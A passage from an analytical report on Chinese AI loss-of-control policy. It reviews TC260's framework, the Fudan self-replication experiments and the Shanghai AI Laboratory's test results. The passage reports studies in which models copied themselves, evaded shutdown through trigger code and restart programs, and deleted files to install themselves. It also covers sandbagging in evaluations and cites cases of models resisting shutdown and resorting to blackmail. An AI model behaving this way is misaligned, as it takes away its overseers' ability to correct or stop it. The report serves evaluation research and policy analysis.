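Broader legislation may follow. According to The Straits Times, a senior Foreign Ministry official told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up research into such legislation. Until such a law or a new standard appears, the most detailed Chinese descriptions of loss of control are in documents that companies can ignore without a direct legal penalty. The binding rules deal mostly with content and data.

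### A domestic plan or a diplomatic document

The meaning of this gap between the framework and the binding rules depends on the framework's main purpose. If it is mainly a plan for Chinese regulators, its guidance on loss of control may later become a standard, but if it is mainly diplomacy, that guidance could serve its purpose without ever leading to a test.

Sheehan and Singer favour the domestic interpretation. They point out that TC260 released version 2.0 at China's annual cybersecurity week, an event for a domestic audience, rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later. China used the UN meetings to present a different initiative, on spreading the use of AI. The framework also contains detailed advice for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, and version 1.0 had already led to Chinese standards. They think its international role is to offer other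 countries an example, not to prepare for any particular agreement. Geopolitechs similarly describes the annual updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence over AI policy without hurrying to issue new binding rules.

The texts also support the diplomatic interpretation. Version 1.0 opens with the aim of implementing China's Global AI Governance Initiative and promoting consensus among governments. According to Geopolitechs, version 2.0 calls for work on global rules through the UN, APEC, the G20 and BRICS, and China's *Science and Technology Daily* presented it to foreign readers under the headline *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*. Version 3.0 goes further and gives a prominent role to the World AI Cooperation Organization, the international body that Geopolitechs had expected to represent China and its allies on AI governance. Thorbecke (2026) argues in *What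 happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that the English release of version 3.0 was "clearly aimed for Western audiences".

The English translation is weaker evidence than Thorbecke suggests, because versions 1.0 and 2.0 also had official translations. The timing is no stronger. Version 3.0 came out shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, where AI was on the agenda, but TC260 had released the two earlier versions in the same month of the year. The role that version 3.0 gives the new international organisation is better evidence, though it shows only that diplomacy is one of the document's purposes. Foreign readers can certainly use it for diplomacy. 郑 recommends version 3.0 as a basis for talks between China and the United States, because its list of specific behaviours gives the two countries something concrete to compare.

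Carnegie's argument that the framework produces standards is the more convincing account of the framework as a whole. A committee that wanted only to impress foreign governments would have little need for separate guidance on developing, deploying, operating and using AI systems, or for a formal standard for grading risks. But the argument is still unproven for loss of control. The evidence Sheehan and Singer rely on is mostly about content labels, and although loss of control has been in the framework since 2024, the clearest domestic result so far is a set of guidelines that names an "operational" version of it.

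Chinese regulators have a practical reason to go further. Wang Lihong, a CAC official, said on 1 September that escapes from test environments showed "extreme loss-of-control risks". AsiaOne reports that CAC officials told a foreign diplomat in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of China's most advanced models, was three to six months behind its leading American rivals. If that estimate was right, Chinese models could soon be capable of the break-ins described in version 3.0's box, and TC260 would have little time to turn its list of behaviours into tests. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, seemed to see less urgency, suggesting in September that Chinese developers might have to advance further before they met the kind of incident reported in the United States.

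## The Fudan University self-replication experiments

In September 2024, TC260 listed self-replication among the dangers of a future AI without citing any experiment. Three months later, four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two freely downloadable models could already copy themselves. Pan and colleagues wrote in their title that AI systems had "surpassed the self-replicating red line". In March 2025, a slightly larger team published a second paper reporting that 11 of 32 systems had copied themselves. The models did replicate, and those that succeeded were weaker than the ones OpenAI and Google had tested. Whether they crossed a red line depends on whose definition one uses and on how much of the work the researchers had done for them beforehand.

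### Two models on one machine

The first experiment used Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion. Both had to be open-weight models, because outsiders can use a model such as OpenAI's o1 only by sending requests to OpenAI's servers. An agent built on o1 could start a second copy of its scaffold, but both copies would still depend on OpenAI, which could stop both at once.

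The researchers gave each system a folder containing its weights, the code of its scaffold and scripts to start the model. Through the scaffold, the model could run commands on the machine, read messages from background programs and announce that it had finished. Before each command, it had to write down what it understood, what it still lacked, what it had learned and a three-step plan. A published log shows that the scaffold also reminded the model to "NEVER give up until you finish the task!!!"

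The instruction was to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device", with no directions on how. A trial counted as a success only if the copy had its own model server and agent running at the end.

Qwen succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and Llama in 5 of 10. Neither model refused. Some runs took more than 30 steps and needed improvisation. In one, the machine lacked the three usual tools for checking whether a network port was free, so the system wrote its own and spent about seven rounds correcting it. In three failed trials, Llama never produced a plan that a person could have followed to make a working copy. In another failed run, the system killed its own model server to resolve a suspected conflict between programs and could not continue.

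Ten trials are enough to show that a model can do something, but they give only a rough success rate. A 95% confidence interval is about 60% to 98% for Qwen and 24% to 76% for Llama, so the gap could be due to chance. The team suggests that Qwen did better because it explored its surroundings more, which is plausible but rests on very little data.

The team first copied systems between two computers on a local network, using compressed versions of the models, but it reports no success rate for those runs. The 14 successes come from later runs on a single isolated machine with eight graphics processors, enough to run the original and the copy side by side.

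### Thirty-two models and a second container

In the second experiment, the copy had to run in a separate container, a software environment isolated from the rest of the machine. To get one, the system had to log in to a simulated cloud service with credentials the researchers had included in the instruction. It then had to transfer its weights and scaffold, install the necessary software, and start the model and the agent. The researchers deliberately left some packages off the software list, so the system had to detect what was missing. Models with more than 30 billion parameters had two hours, and smaller ones had 40 minutes. At the end, a tester sent the copy a greeting to check that it responded.

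Each of the 32 systems had ten trials. Eleven systems succeeded at least once, although a few passages in the paper give the number as nine, probably a leftover from an earlier draft. The systems built on Mistral Large and on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 each succeeded in 7 trials. The smallest successful model, a Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, succeeded in 3 and can run on a personal computer. *Self-replication AI already can do it*, a popular account of the paper, identifies a version of Qwen2 from June 2024 as the earliest released model to succeed. A model with this ability had therefore been publicly available for about six months before anyone at Fudan reported the ability.

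More capable models replicated themselves more often. Their success rates correlated at 0.69 with their scores on LiveBench, a broad test of skills such as coding and reasoning. That correlation suggests that differences in score account for about half of the variation in success. Only models that scored above 39 could replicate themselves. This simple kind of replication therefore looks like a by-product of skill at ordinary computer administration, and a developer would struggle to leave it out of an otherwise capable model.

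The ability to self-replicate would be hard to train away. Pan and colleagues suggest removing material about language models from the training data, though they admit this could make a model worse at coding. They also want developers to train models to refuse requests to replicate. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a review posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that a user can ask for the same sequence of file operations without mentioning replication. A model that refused every such request would be useless for much routine work.

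### Avoiding shutdown and making chains of copies

Both papers also describe more alarming scenarios. In the first paper's shutdown test, the researchers added code that detected an attempt to stop the system and then told the system to copy itself. The original shut down, but a copy containing the same code survived. The model therefore did only the copying, since the researchers had supplied the trigger and the aim. In the chain test, they told the system to copy itself and to pass the instruction on to its copy. Both models managed this at least once. The paper gives no success rate for either scenario.

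The second paper reports tests of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in three further scenarios. When the target container lacked software, free network ports or disk space, the system still installed itself, in some cases by stopping other services or deleting files. When the researchers told it to prevent its process from being killed, it set up a background program that restarted the process after they killed it.

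The third scenario is the closest either paper comes to unprompted replication. The researchers wrote a file announcing that the old version of the system would be permanently shut down and replaced because of its self-replication risk. They asked the system to analyse the file and "try to maintain the system's persistent operation" during the upgrade. The system copied itself to another device. The group's project page, *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, says the AI learned of the planned shutdown while "doing an irrelevant task".

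That description is misleading. The task was about the upgrade, the instruction asked for continuous operation, and the file mentioned replication. A human administrator with the same instruction might well have started a second copy of the service. The case does show that an agent can replicate to complete a task that nobody had described as replication, which resembles the trigger in version 3.0 of TC260's framework. But it is a single success with one model, so it is not evidence of how often this would happen.

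### Whose red line the systems crossed

The Fudan researchers argue that AI has already crossed the line on self-replication, which scientists and leading companies treat as a limit it must not cross. OpenAI and Google tested their best models for self-replication and reported the lowest level of risk, but the researchers report that weaker models then replicated themselves at Fudan.

The first premise depends on where the line is drawn, which is disputed. Pan and colleagues write that OpenAI counted "self-replication with minimal human instruction" among its critical risks. The second paper quotes more of the same OpenAI framework, showing a far more demanding threshold. To reach the critical level through self-replication, a model had to be able to "profitably survive and replicate in the wild". It could also reach that level by being able to steal its own weights past current security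 or conduct AI research entirely by itself. No Fudan system demonstrated any of these abilities. The LessWrong review concludes that the systems also fell short of METR's broader 2023 definition.

The red line in the 2024 IDAIS statement is easier to cross, because it forbids the ability to replicate without human approval and assistance. The Fudan researchers gave approval by ordering the replication, and the prepared folder was arguably assistance, but an instructed trial is still reasonable evidence of that ability. The first paper's title is therefore defensible under the IDAIS definition of the red line but wrong under OpenAI's.

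Critics doubted that self-replication was a useful red line if it was so easy to achieve. In a December 2024 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Joseph Miller called it "just another programming task that is not especially difficult" and saw no clear link between it and self-improvement. In the same discussion, Will Howard observed that computer viruses have long copied themselves. He suggested that they have not become a major threat to humanity because they can't get around serious attempts to fix the weakness they exploit, and because they gain no new abilities by spreading. He saw no significant advance on either point in the paper. One commenter on LessWrong added that a virus could carry a language model, and people could call that self-replicating AI too.

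The comparison with computer viruses is fair in that both copy themselves, but an ordinary virus follows fixed code, while the Fudan agents dealt with obstacles nobody had prepared them for, such as the missing network tools. This flexibility would matter if defenders were trying to stop the copying, which nobody did in these experiments.

### Why OpenAI and Google had reported failures

Pan and colleagues report that small open-weight models could copy themselves, while stronger models failed in tests at OpenAI and Google. They say those companies did not draw out what their models could do. They say they used almost the same method and changed only how the scaffold makes the model think, adding more planning steps and an explicit list of what is missing. In the second paper, the team adds that companies disclose too little about their scaffolds and tasks for anyone to identify the cause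 of the difference in results.

The Fudan researchers describe their scaffold somewhat inconsistently. In the second paper, they present it as a general-purpose design that follows established practice, but on the project page they call it "optimized" and credit a "novel capability elicitation technique". An ordinary scaffold is a weak explanation for why others failed, and the claim to have used the same method needs qualifying if the scaffold was special.

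The tasks also differed. According to a comparison on the project page, OpenAI and Google had their models install a different model, Mistral 7B, and METR's task used an older one, GPT-J. Google also required a working web agent, and OpenAI a server that checked users through a Bitcoin wallet. The Fudan systems started with a working installation of themselves and start-up scripts, but their task was harder in one respect because they had to complete the whole sequence in one run. OpenAI also graded strictly. Its staff rejected o3-mini's apparent successes after reading through them and finding that the model had silently left major parts of each task undone.

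The model, scaffold and task all changed at once, so the results don't show which change mattered. A cleaner experiment would run the same models on both sets of tasks with both scaffolds. The Fudan researchers could have included closed models by having them copy an open model's weights instead of their own, as Air, Volkov and colleagues later did for Palisade Research in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). The Fudan researchers were probably right that companies had underestimated what a better scaffold could achieve, but they did not show that OpenAI or Google had run the same test and reached the wrong result.

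### What the researchers supplied

An escape from a developer's control would need more than copying. The table sets out the further steps and who carried them out.

| What an escape needs | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Already in the system's working folder | Already in the system's working folder |
| A machine to run on | The same machine, with processors to spare | A container, available through a login in the instruction |
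| A working installation | The system did this, with start-up scripts at hand | The system did this, and also found the missing software |
| Survival when people try to remove the copy | Researchers wrote the code that triggered copying at shutdown | A restart program survived one attempt to kill the process |
| A tendency to replicate | Researchers gave the order | Researchers gave the order, apart from the upgrade case |

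If a company guards its model's weights, the model would first have to get access to them, then move them past any monitoring and set them up on unfamiliar hardware. The files are also large. The larger Qwen model takes up about 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the biggest commercial models are probably much larger. The weights of open-weight models are already available, so the Fudan experiments are more worrying for these models, the kind they tested, than for closed ones.

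The second paper's comparison with other tests lists the login step under "resource acquisition", but that label is inaccurate because the researchers provided the computing resources, as the paper also states. Logging in with a supplied password is very different from earning the money for a server or breaking into one.

Neither paper tested whether a copy could survive a determined effort to remove it. The restart program in the second paper worked against a person who killed one process, but it would not have worked against someone who deleted the container, which the researchers did after every trial. A copy on a machine that its opponents can't reach would be much harder to remove, but no copy in either experiment reached such a machine.

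Finally, the success rates measure obedience as well as skill. Both models in the first experiment agreed to replicate in every trial, so Qwen's success in 9 out of 10 trials shows how well it follows that instruction, not how likely it is to replicate without being told to. The later study *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) explicitly separates the ability to replicate from the risk of it, reporting that models with identical replication success rates can have very different risk profiles.

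All of these results concern models released in 2024 or early 2025, and newer systems have overtaken them. Air and colleagues note that the Fudan systems had direct access to the target machine, whereas their own agents had to break in. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success on the institute's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Several of the gaps in the table were real limits of the Fudan evidence, but they are not lasting limits on what AI can do.

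### The authors' replies and later work

The Fudan researchers anticipated most of these objections. They point out that other evaluators also assign the task by hand, and that a malicious person or a web page with hidden instructions could give the same order. This is a good answer if the worry is misuse. But it changes the threat model, because a person then acts first, and control is lost only later, when neither that person nor anyone else can recall the copies.

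The Fudan researchers treat acquiring computing power and self-replication as separate abilities, and their first paper leaves combining the two to future work. They add that people increasingly give agents access to other machines for convenience, and that an agent may find a password in a file. That seems right, and increasingly so as companies let agents manage servers.

The team answers the charge that the systems merely copied files by saying that its criterion requires a working, separate system. The second paper distinguishes three levels of separation: a different process, a different software environment and different hardware. On this scale, the counted trials of the first experiment reached the first level. The second experiment reached the second level, because the copy had its own processor but ran inside the same physical server. Only the early runs between two computers, which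 have no reported success rate, clearly reached the third.

The authors concede that they mainly measured capability. As evidence of propensity, they cite Apollo Research's finding that models sometimes tried to copy what they believed were their own weights when they expected to be replaced. Greg Colbourn, who posted the first paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the two findings together "pretty much" closed the loop on misaligned AI escaping. His argument assumes that one system would have both the inclination and the skill, and would still have both outside a laboratory. The Fudan group tried to show the two together only in the upgrade scenario.

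*Science of Frontier AI Risk Evaluation and Discovery*, a later research agenda from Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, refers to the Fudan experiments as "our work" and advises against unconditional statements that a model "crossed the self-replication red line". It proposes that evaluators always report the model, scaffold, environment, task and budget, then the ability they observed, and then the risk it implies. It also says that copying in a "toy local environment" implies a different risk from spreading across vulnerable machines.

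This nearly corrects the first paper's title. Under the new rule, the headline result would be that Qwen2.5 made a running copy of itself in 9 of 10 attempts when told to, with a scaffold that forced it to plan and on an isolated machine that held its own weights. That sentence would be much more useful to a regulator, because it shows which condition to change in the next test.

The agenda also lists work on some of the missing steps. One project tests whether agents can take full control of realistic computer systems, which is relevant to how a model might obtain a machine. Another studies agents that rewrite their own scaffolds after failing. A third finds that larger models and reasoning models are more likely to recognise a safety test and behave differently in it. This would make it harder to measure reliably whether models tend to replicate.

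### Reception in the press and in policy

The first paper reached the general press within weeks, when Cuthbertson (2025) covered it for The Independent in *AI crosses ‘red line’ after learning to replicate itself*. The word "learning" is misleading, since the researchers used the models as their developers had released them and did not train them to replicate. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, presented the paper in his newsletter Import AI (2025) as evidence that Chinese scientists worry about self-replication just as Western ones do.

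The project page includes endorsements, one of them from Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French organisation CeSIA, who said that AI had crossed one of the few relatively clear red lines. The page calls CeSIA the "France AI Safety Institute", but it is a non-profit, not a government body. The research group also says that the British prime minister's AI adviser expressed concern to its members, and that it worked on the issue with Google DeepMind and Anthropic at the Paris AI summit of February 2025. The page warns of existential risk but also presents self-replicating AI as a scientific breakthrough with benefits for planetary exploration. It cites both papers as preprints and lists no journal or conference version.

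Specialists were mostly less impressed. David Manheim agreed with Miller on the Effective Altruism Forum that the paper should not change the mind of anyone who had been paying attention, but thought it might usefully surprise people who still dismissed such abilities as science fiction. He also thought OpenAI's best model was already "shockingly close" to being able to hack and to earn money, the two abilities Miller had said were missing. The LessWrong review called the task "rather trivial" and the trials too few, but accepted that the team had plausibly demonstrated self-replication.

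The experiments have a modest place in policy documents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites both papers among recent work that makes the risk of losing control easier to assess. It treats such results as evidence about component abilities, not as evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* is more cautious about the whole field. It rates the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies it assessed point in opposite directions. It also found that no study of any dangerous property had results that were highly likely to carry over to real use.

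In China, the visible follow-up has come from other researchers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, put self-replication in a yellow zone, short of its red line. The newsletter AI Safety in China has also noted Chinese work on quantifying the risk. The Fudan experiments came too late to be the origin of the term "self-replication" in TC260's framework, and they did not lead to its being listed among the model defects in version 3.0.

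## The Shanghai AI Laboratory framework and its test results

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report on tests of 18 models. It concluded that none had crossed a red line for any risk. Seven months earlier, the Fudan researchers had announced that two of the same models, both open-weight, had passed the self-replicating red line. The report applies a framework that the Laboratory wrote with Concordia AI, the Chinese organisation behind the newsletter AI Safety in China. The two Shanghai groups disagree mainly about how to define a red line.

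### Who wrote the framework and what it covers

The Laboratory and Concordia AI released the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), which covers the conference, calls it China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. The framework is a guideline for developers on how to identify risks, set thresholds, run evaluations and choose safeguards. The Laboratory has no regulatory powers, so developers don't have to follow the framework.

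The underlying idea has some official support. In 2024, Zhou Bowen, the Laboratory's director, proposed a "45-degree law", under which safety should improve in proportion to capability, forming a diagonal line when the two are plotted against each other. At the 2025 conference, an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning body, praised it as a leading domestic example of thinking about frontier safety. Zhou's academic web page describes the technical report as "adopted by international AI safety institutions", but does not name any.

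The framework has four categories of risk, each with its own source:

| Category | Source of the threat |
|---|---|
| Misuse | Malicious outsiders |
| Loss of control | A model's tendency to undermine control |
| Accident | Human operating errors or a model's misjudgement |
| Systemic | A mismatch between the technology and existing institutions |

These categories separate events that TC260 has sometimes grouped under "loss of control". Under them, a traffic system failure caused by an operator's mistake is an accident, and extremists' use of AI to design a weapon is misuse. "Systemic" has a narrower meaning here than in the EU's AI Act, where systemic risk includes loss of control.

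The Shanghai framework defines loss of control as general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". This definition is stricter than the EU Code's. An agent that broke out of a test but was back under control the same day would probably not meet it.

The definition includes both active loss of control and the passive kind, in which human oversight gradually declines. But the framework attributes the whole category to a model's tendency to undermine control, which fits only the active kind. In the earlier example, the hospital managers didn't dare to shut down an honest purchasing agent, so they had lost control of a system with no such tendency. The Laboratory's tests have the same gap because they measure what models do, not how much people have come to depend on them.

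### How the red and yellow lines work

The framework's E-T-C analysis breaks each threat into three conditions: the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. These correspond closely to the opportunity, motive and means that METR looked for inside AI companies.

Suppose a developer runs a coding agent on a cluster with spare processors and an open internet connection. The agent tends to resist replacement and can install a working copy of itself on an unfamiliar machine. Because the environment, the tendency and the ability are all present, the developer should take the possibility of an escape seriously. Closing the connection would remove the agent's route out of the cluster without changing its capabilities.

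A red line in this framework is an unacceptable outcome. A yellow line is a concrete threat scenario that could contribute to such an outcome, and it serves as an early warning. Together they create three zones:

- **Green:** the developer can deploy the model routinely and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control deployment.
- **Red:** the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk enough.

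The rule for the red zone can stop development as well as release, but no developer has to obey it.

To test persuasion, the Laboratory's researchers recruited 8,913 people and had models argue against their initial opinions on subjects such as nuclear energy. They set the yellow line at a 60% success rate. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 exceeded it at 63.1%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was just under at 58.3%. The red line was severe or autonomous mass manipulation, which the researchers conceded they could not fully assess with single, short conversations.

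This concession makes the finding that no model has crossed a red line less reassuring than it sounds. If a red line is an outcome in the world, a laboratory test can show that a model has some of what the outcome requires, but it can rarely show that the line has been crossed. Most of the useful information comes from the yellow lines.

### What it takes from Western work and what it changes

The Laboratory draws openly on Western sources. The July 2025 report cites Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR on frontier risks. Its honesty test comes from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and it uses Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. Concordia AI says the framework resembles frontier safety frameworks elsewhere.

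The Shanghai framework, however, keeps self-replication as a separate area for testing, whereas OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all dropped their thresholds for it. It also adds collusion, in which several agents work together to commit fraud. The Laboratory compares models from competing companies, while a company's framework normally applies to its own models. The Laboratory also develops models, but it included none of them in either of its two rounds of tests.

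The first round covered models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that were available by 10 July 2025. An updated version of the report, dated 15 February 2026, covers 13 newer models. Eight are Chinese, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.7, and the others include OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers have since released more capable models, so both rounds are best read as a record of how the Laboratory tests and grades models.

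The table shows the three areas that bear on loss of control. The zones are the Laboratory's overall grades for each experiment in 2025.

| Area | Behaviour tested in 2025 | Zone in 2025 | Added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Lying under pressure | Green | Dishonesty caused by slightly contaminated training data |
| Strategic deception | Deliberate under-performance in tests | Yellow | None |
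| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing aligned while pursuing a hidden objective | Green | Agents that change through their memory and tools; agents on a social network |
| Self-replication | Deploying a complete working copy on other machines | Yellow | Copying under repeated threats of termination |

A risk can be graded yellow when only some models reach the yellow zone. For deception and self-replication, most models stayed in the green zone, and only certain reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, reached yellow.

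### Tests of deception

In the honesty test, testers first ask neutral questions to establish what a model treats as true, then apply pressure designed to make it state something else, and finally ask whether it lied. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 71% for honesty, compared with 48% for DeepSeek's R1 and 45% for DeepSeek's V3. All three scored between 67% and 69% for accuracy, so a difference in knowledge does not explain the gap.

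The Laboratory still graded the experiment green overall, which suggests that it tolerates a lot of lying before it issues a warning. This may be reasonable, because the test measures whether a model says something false when a prompt pushes it to, which is different from misleading its developers to avoid correction.

Sandbagging, or deliberate under-performance, is closer to deceptive evasion of oversight. The testers kept task difficulty constant and varied the evaluation context, so that a drop in performance was less likely to reflect a lack of ability. They report that some advanced models changed their behaviour in ways "consistent with instrumental scheming". That wording is suitably cautious, because a model might also respond to a change of context for reasons other than a hidden aim. But if some models hold back when they suspect a test, the Laboratory's green grades in other areas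 are less reliable too.

In the 2026 version, the researchers examined how dishonesty might arise by accident and found that a model could become dishonest in unrelated subjects when as little as 1% to 5% of its additional training data was flawed. Reducing the share of flawed examples improved honesty only slightly. This is especially relevant to open-weight models, since a company that adapts one for customer service could make it less honest without noticing, and the original developer would have no opportunity to check.

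### Uncontrolled AI research

The phrase "uncontrolled AI R&D" might suggest the danger that Google and Anthropic describe, in which AI systems take over research and speed it up until people can't keep pace. Zheng Nanning, a Chinese computer scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, gave a similar warning at that year's World AI Conference. According to Concordia AI, he said an AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control".

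The Laboratory's 2025 experiment defines the risk differently, as a model that appears to share its developers' objectives during development but secretly pursues another. A model could have a hidden objective without being good at research, or the reverse. The green grade therefore provides little evidence about how close AI was to automating its own development. Anthropic's threshold for automated research addresses a different danger with nearly the same name.

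The 2026 version gives the original experiment a clearer name, "deceptive alignment evaluation", and adds two others. One tests for "mis-evolution", in which an agent changes for the worse as it gains experience. For example, it may store an unsafe shortcut in its memory or build a harmful tool, then keep using it. The researchers found that such problems persisted at levels they considered significant, and that reminding agents about safety gave only "superficial protection". Mis-evolution could plausibly lead to a modest loss of control, because an agent that passed every test at release might behave differently after six months of work.

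The other experiment examined whether agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, would pick up unsafe behavior from one another's posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The researchers tentatively concluded that these interactions may not make the agents less safe.

### Self-replication and the scenario added in 2026

The Laboratory defines self-replication as an agent deploying "a complete, functional replica of itself" on other machines or clusters without human supervision. The copy must include the model's weights, the application code and the software environment. In the 2025 summary table, the Laboratory grades each experiment on a six-step scale, with two steps for each zone. It rejected the idea that models had crossed a red line, but it graded self-replication higher than any other risk it tested, at the fourth step, which is the top of yellow. Sandbagging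 is at the third step, lying under pressure at the second, and uncontrolled AI research at the first.

The scenario it added in 2026 combines scarce resources with persistent threats of termination to test for "resource proliferation" and "survival-driven behaviors". This comes closer to measuring propensity than the Fudan tests, in which researchers instructed models to copy themselves.

An agent might serve customers from one overloaded server and keep receiving notices that its process will end. It could ask its operator what to do, start one backup, or fill the cluster with 20 copies. Starting 20 copies takes much the same technical skill as starting one, but would reveal a far more worrying tendency. A test that recorded only whether copying succeeded would give the last two responses the same result.

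Even so, the testers choose the threat and the shortage, so the results can't show how often a model would copy itself in ordinary use.

The update is also harder to use for making decisions. Its overview table no longer gives a zone for each experiment, and neither the abstract nor the introduction repeats the finding that no model had crossed a red line. They describe new ways models can fail and some possible remedies, but a developer deciding whether to suspend a model would also need a zone rating.

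### Why two groups in Shanghai reached different verdicts

The Laboratory's 2025 list classes both models from Fudan's first experiment as standard models. Only certain reasoning models reached the yellow zone, so the Laboratory apparently placed both in the green zone, although Fudan said they had crossed a red line.

| | Fudan University | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Red line | Making a working copy without human help | An unacceptable outcome |
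| Role of replication | Crosses the line by itself | A capability that could contribute to the outcome |
| Where the copy runs | The same machine, or a container on the same server, in the counted trials | Other machines or clusters |
| Verdict on the two models | Red line crossed | Not crossed, and apparently green |

The verdicts conflict, but the observations behind them may be compatible. A model may be able to copy itself on an isolated machine but lack the tendency, or the access to other machines, needed to escape. The model in the discussion of the EU Code, which copied itself only when told to, would have crossed Fudan's line the first time it succeeded. Under E-T-C analysis, it has the capability but has shown no sign of acting as a threat, and its environment depends on where the company deploys it.

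The Laboratory's approach is better suited to deciding what to do with a model. Combining Fudan's red line with the Laboratory's rule for the red zone would have required developers to suspend models small enough to run on a personal computer, which people had already downloaded and could keep using anyway. But Fudan's definition lets another team repeat the test and get a clear answer. The Laboratory's red line is so far beyond what a short test can show that a model might cross it before anyone recorded the crossing. The yellow line therefore needs to be strict, with a published number for each risk, as there is for persuasion.

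The scientists' position was also changing. In the same month as the Laboratory's report, the fourth IDAIS meeting issued a statement calling for behavioural red lines that outsiders can verify. Concordia AI notes that the statement's signatories, who included researchers from the Laboratory, agreed that some systems already show "the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety efforts. This wording is more alarming than the technical report's, but the two are compatible if undermining control in an experiment counts as a yellow-line event.

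### What Chinese companies have promised

METR's December 2025 list of twelve companies with frontier safety policies contains no Chinese developer, though it does include the non-Western companies Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Chinese companies have instead made their main joint promises through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, drafted the AIIA's AI Safety Commitments in December 2024.

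Seventeen companies signed at first, and five more, including phone maker Honor and telecoms company ZTE, had joined by July 2025. The first five commitments concern safety teams, testing, data security, infrastructure security and transparency about models. The sixth was originally to research frontier safety, and it mentioned agents and embodied AI (systems such as robots).

CAICT revised the commitments in July 2025. Signatories now also promise to prevent risks in "frontier fields", to improve their assessment of AI misuse in high-risk situations, and to take part in international exchanges. Concordia AI points out that the revision removed the references to agents and embodied AI and did not define the frontier risks it refers to. Misuse is therefore the only frontier risk that the sixth commitment describes. A company could keep every promise without testing whether its agents copy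 themselves, deceive evaluators or resist shutdown.

In the same month, 18 of the 22 signatories disclosed how they were carrying out the commitments. CAICT published 43 practices in areas such as safety teams, risk baselines, adversarial testing and emergency response. Concordia AI found the practices fairly generic, with little detail about any individual company.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 2026) discusses loss of control in *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, a report on safety practice in the AI industry. It describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 trials, and another in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to avoid being turned off. It recommends testing models for deception and treats self-aware AI as a distant possibility.

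CAICT's report uses Alibaba as its example of how a company sets basic limits, and Alibaba's main concerns are personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. Its example of thresholds for frontier risk is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and its examples of tests for deception come from Anthropic, Apollo Research and OpenAI. It does not mention the Shanghai framework. Because the report is meant to promote Chinese industry practice, it would probably have included comparable thresholds for loss of control if a Chinese company had published them.

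### What they have published on loss of control

More recent disclosures are mostly about related risks. In August 2026, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. It did so because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This shows that a Chinese developer will delay a release because of a dangerous capability. Hacking skill could also help a model escape, but Z.ai's stated concern was the capability itself. Even after a two-week delay, Z.ai can't recall the weights once they are public.

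DeepSeek has come closer to the subject by describing how it mitigates reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by means its developers did not intend. This is close to the behaviour that TC260 now warns about. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's work in October 2026, along with a new safety department at ByteDance. Z.ai and MiniMax had to disclose information about their businesses to investors when they went public, and *AI Safety in China #25* treats the resulting documents as a new source on how the companies think about safety.

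*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that companies' assessments of their own models follow no common standard and that nobody independently verifies them. To help address this, Concordia AI runs a platform that tracks models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic, for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. The platform makes comparison easier, but Concordia AI cannot require developers to respond.

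The Laboratory may have more influence through standards than through voluntary adoption. Zhou Bowen chairs a new working group on AI standards, apparently within TC260, with vice-chairs from CAICT, the Ministry of Public Security's research institute and other official bodies. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Four days later, TC260 listed agent safety among its priorities for the year. A standard on agents could require developers to run the Laboratory's replication and deception tests and publish how the results compare with fixed yellow lines.

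## What Western replication tests measure and find

The Fudan researchers gave their systems a folder of weights and a machine to run on. British and American evaluators have paid more attention to the steps before and after the copying, which are how a model would obtain its weights, find a computer, and keep the copy running. Until 2026 they mostly tested these steps one at a time. Two studies published that year combined several of them. In one, by Anthropic, a Chinese open-weight model spread a much smaller model across a network of eight machines.

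### Replication in four parts

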